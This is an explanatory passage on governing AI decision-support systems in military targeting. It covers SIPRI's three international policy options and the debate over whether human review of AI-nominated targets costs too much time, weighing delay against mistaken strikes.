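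According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A ban on autonomous weapons would not apply if a person approved each strike.

OpenAI's published contract terms bar the Pentagon from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore loosens if the department relaxes its policy.

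Suppliers also have trouble checking what customers do on classified networks, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. They may help most through technical work, such as testing their models on targeting summaries, telling customers how often the models leave out signs of civilians, and giving notice before an update changes the results.

### SIPRI's three options

In their comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for states to deal with AI-DSS internationally.

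States could add AI-DSS to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats have already spent a decade on human control and the automation of targeting. But the group holding those talks deliberately avoids focusing on any one technology, so it could overlook problems specific to AI. It would also have to choose between covering only the AI-DSS that most resemble weapons and covering so many uses that the discussion became superficial. The narrower scope might include FIRESTORM but leave out the detection model that first mistook the harvester for a gun.

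A separate process could cover AI-DSS throughout the targeting cycle and draw on the regulation of AI in fields such as healthcare. It would need time, money and new expertise, and states would first have to agree on what to discuss. It might also produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons, since the same system can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how a force uses it. An expert group within an existing forum would reduce some of these problems.

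States could also rely on broader talks about military AI instead of taking a specific approach. This would be flexible and avoid arguments over definitions, but the results would probably be too general to deal with particular risks.

Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, but they do not choose among the three options. They think the answer will depend on political will. A dedicated expert group seems the best fit for linked systems, because errors can begin long before any weapon is involved. It would take years, but armed forces can adopt provenance records and joint tests without waiting for it.

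### The objection that delay costs lives

Any safeguard that adds a check can delay a strike, and people can be killed during the delay. An enemy howitzer firing two rounds a minute can fire 40 more during a 20-minute review. Lowrance and colleagues expect a war between major powers to involve thousands of targets a day, many of them mobile and able to shoot first. If AI finds targets faster than analysts can inspect them, the targets queue up, and the information about them gets older.

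A broader argument is that AI gives militaries an advantage by speeding up decisions. Military planners often describe combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side gains the initiative. ABC 17 News quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, who said AI was "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must do this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent attention to the risks, accepts that faster decisions can materially affect the outcome of a battle. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the United States "absolutely" had to stay ahead.

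Researchers disagree most sharply over how many outputs people should check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. Lowrance and colleagues consider this too cautious and slow in some circumstances. At five minutes for each of five stages, 1,000 nominations a day would require about 52 reviewers and add 25 minutes to each target. A force that now needs hundreds fewer staff could probably find the reviewers, but whether it can wait 25 minutes depends on the target.

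When the target is a missile in flight or a gun that is firing, there is often no time for another check, so commanders have to do more of the checking beforehand, as NATO does for time-sensitive targets. When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, checking again usually has little military downside. The school in Minab was such a building, and Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on it. If the reports are right, the information needed to prevent the strike was already available, and acting on it would have taken little time.

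Some safeguards add little delay. Software can compare source identifiers or pass on a second label in a fraction of a second, and joint testing happens before the fighting starts. These safeguards can also save time, because staff who know which flags are doubtful do not have to treat every flag the same way.

Speed is also worth less when many of the targets are wrong. In the shared-data example, the careful reviewer stops 238 mistaken strikes and loses four valid targets. If the two systems' errors are independent, the same reviewer stops only about 20 and still loses four valid targets. The case for delay is much weaker when the earlier systems have proved accurate, so a force that wants to move faster has good reason to measure their errors.

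Safeguards should also change as the systems do. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports congressional oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. Commanders could use joint test results to decide when to loosen restrictions, and to tighten them again if an update makes the results worse.
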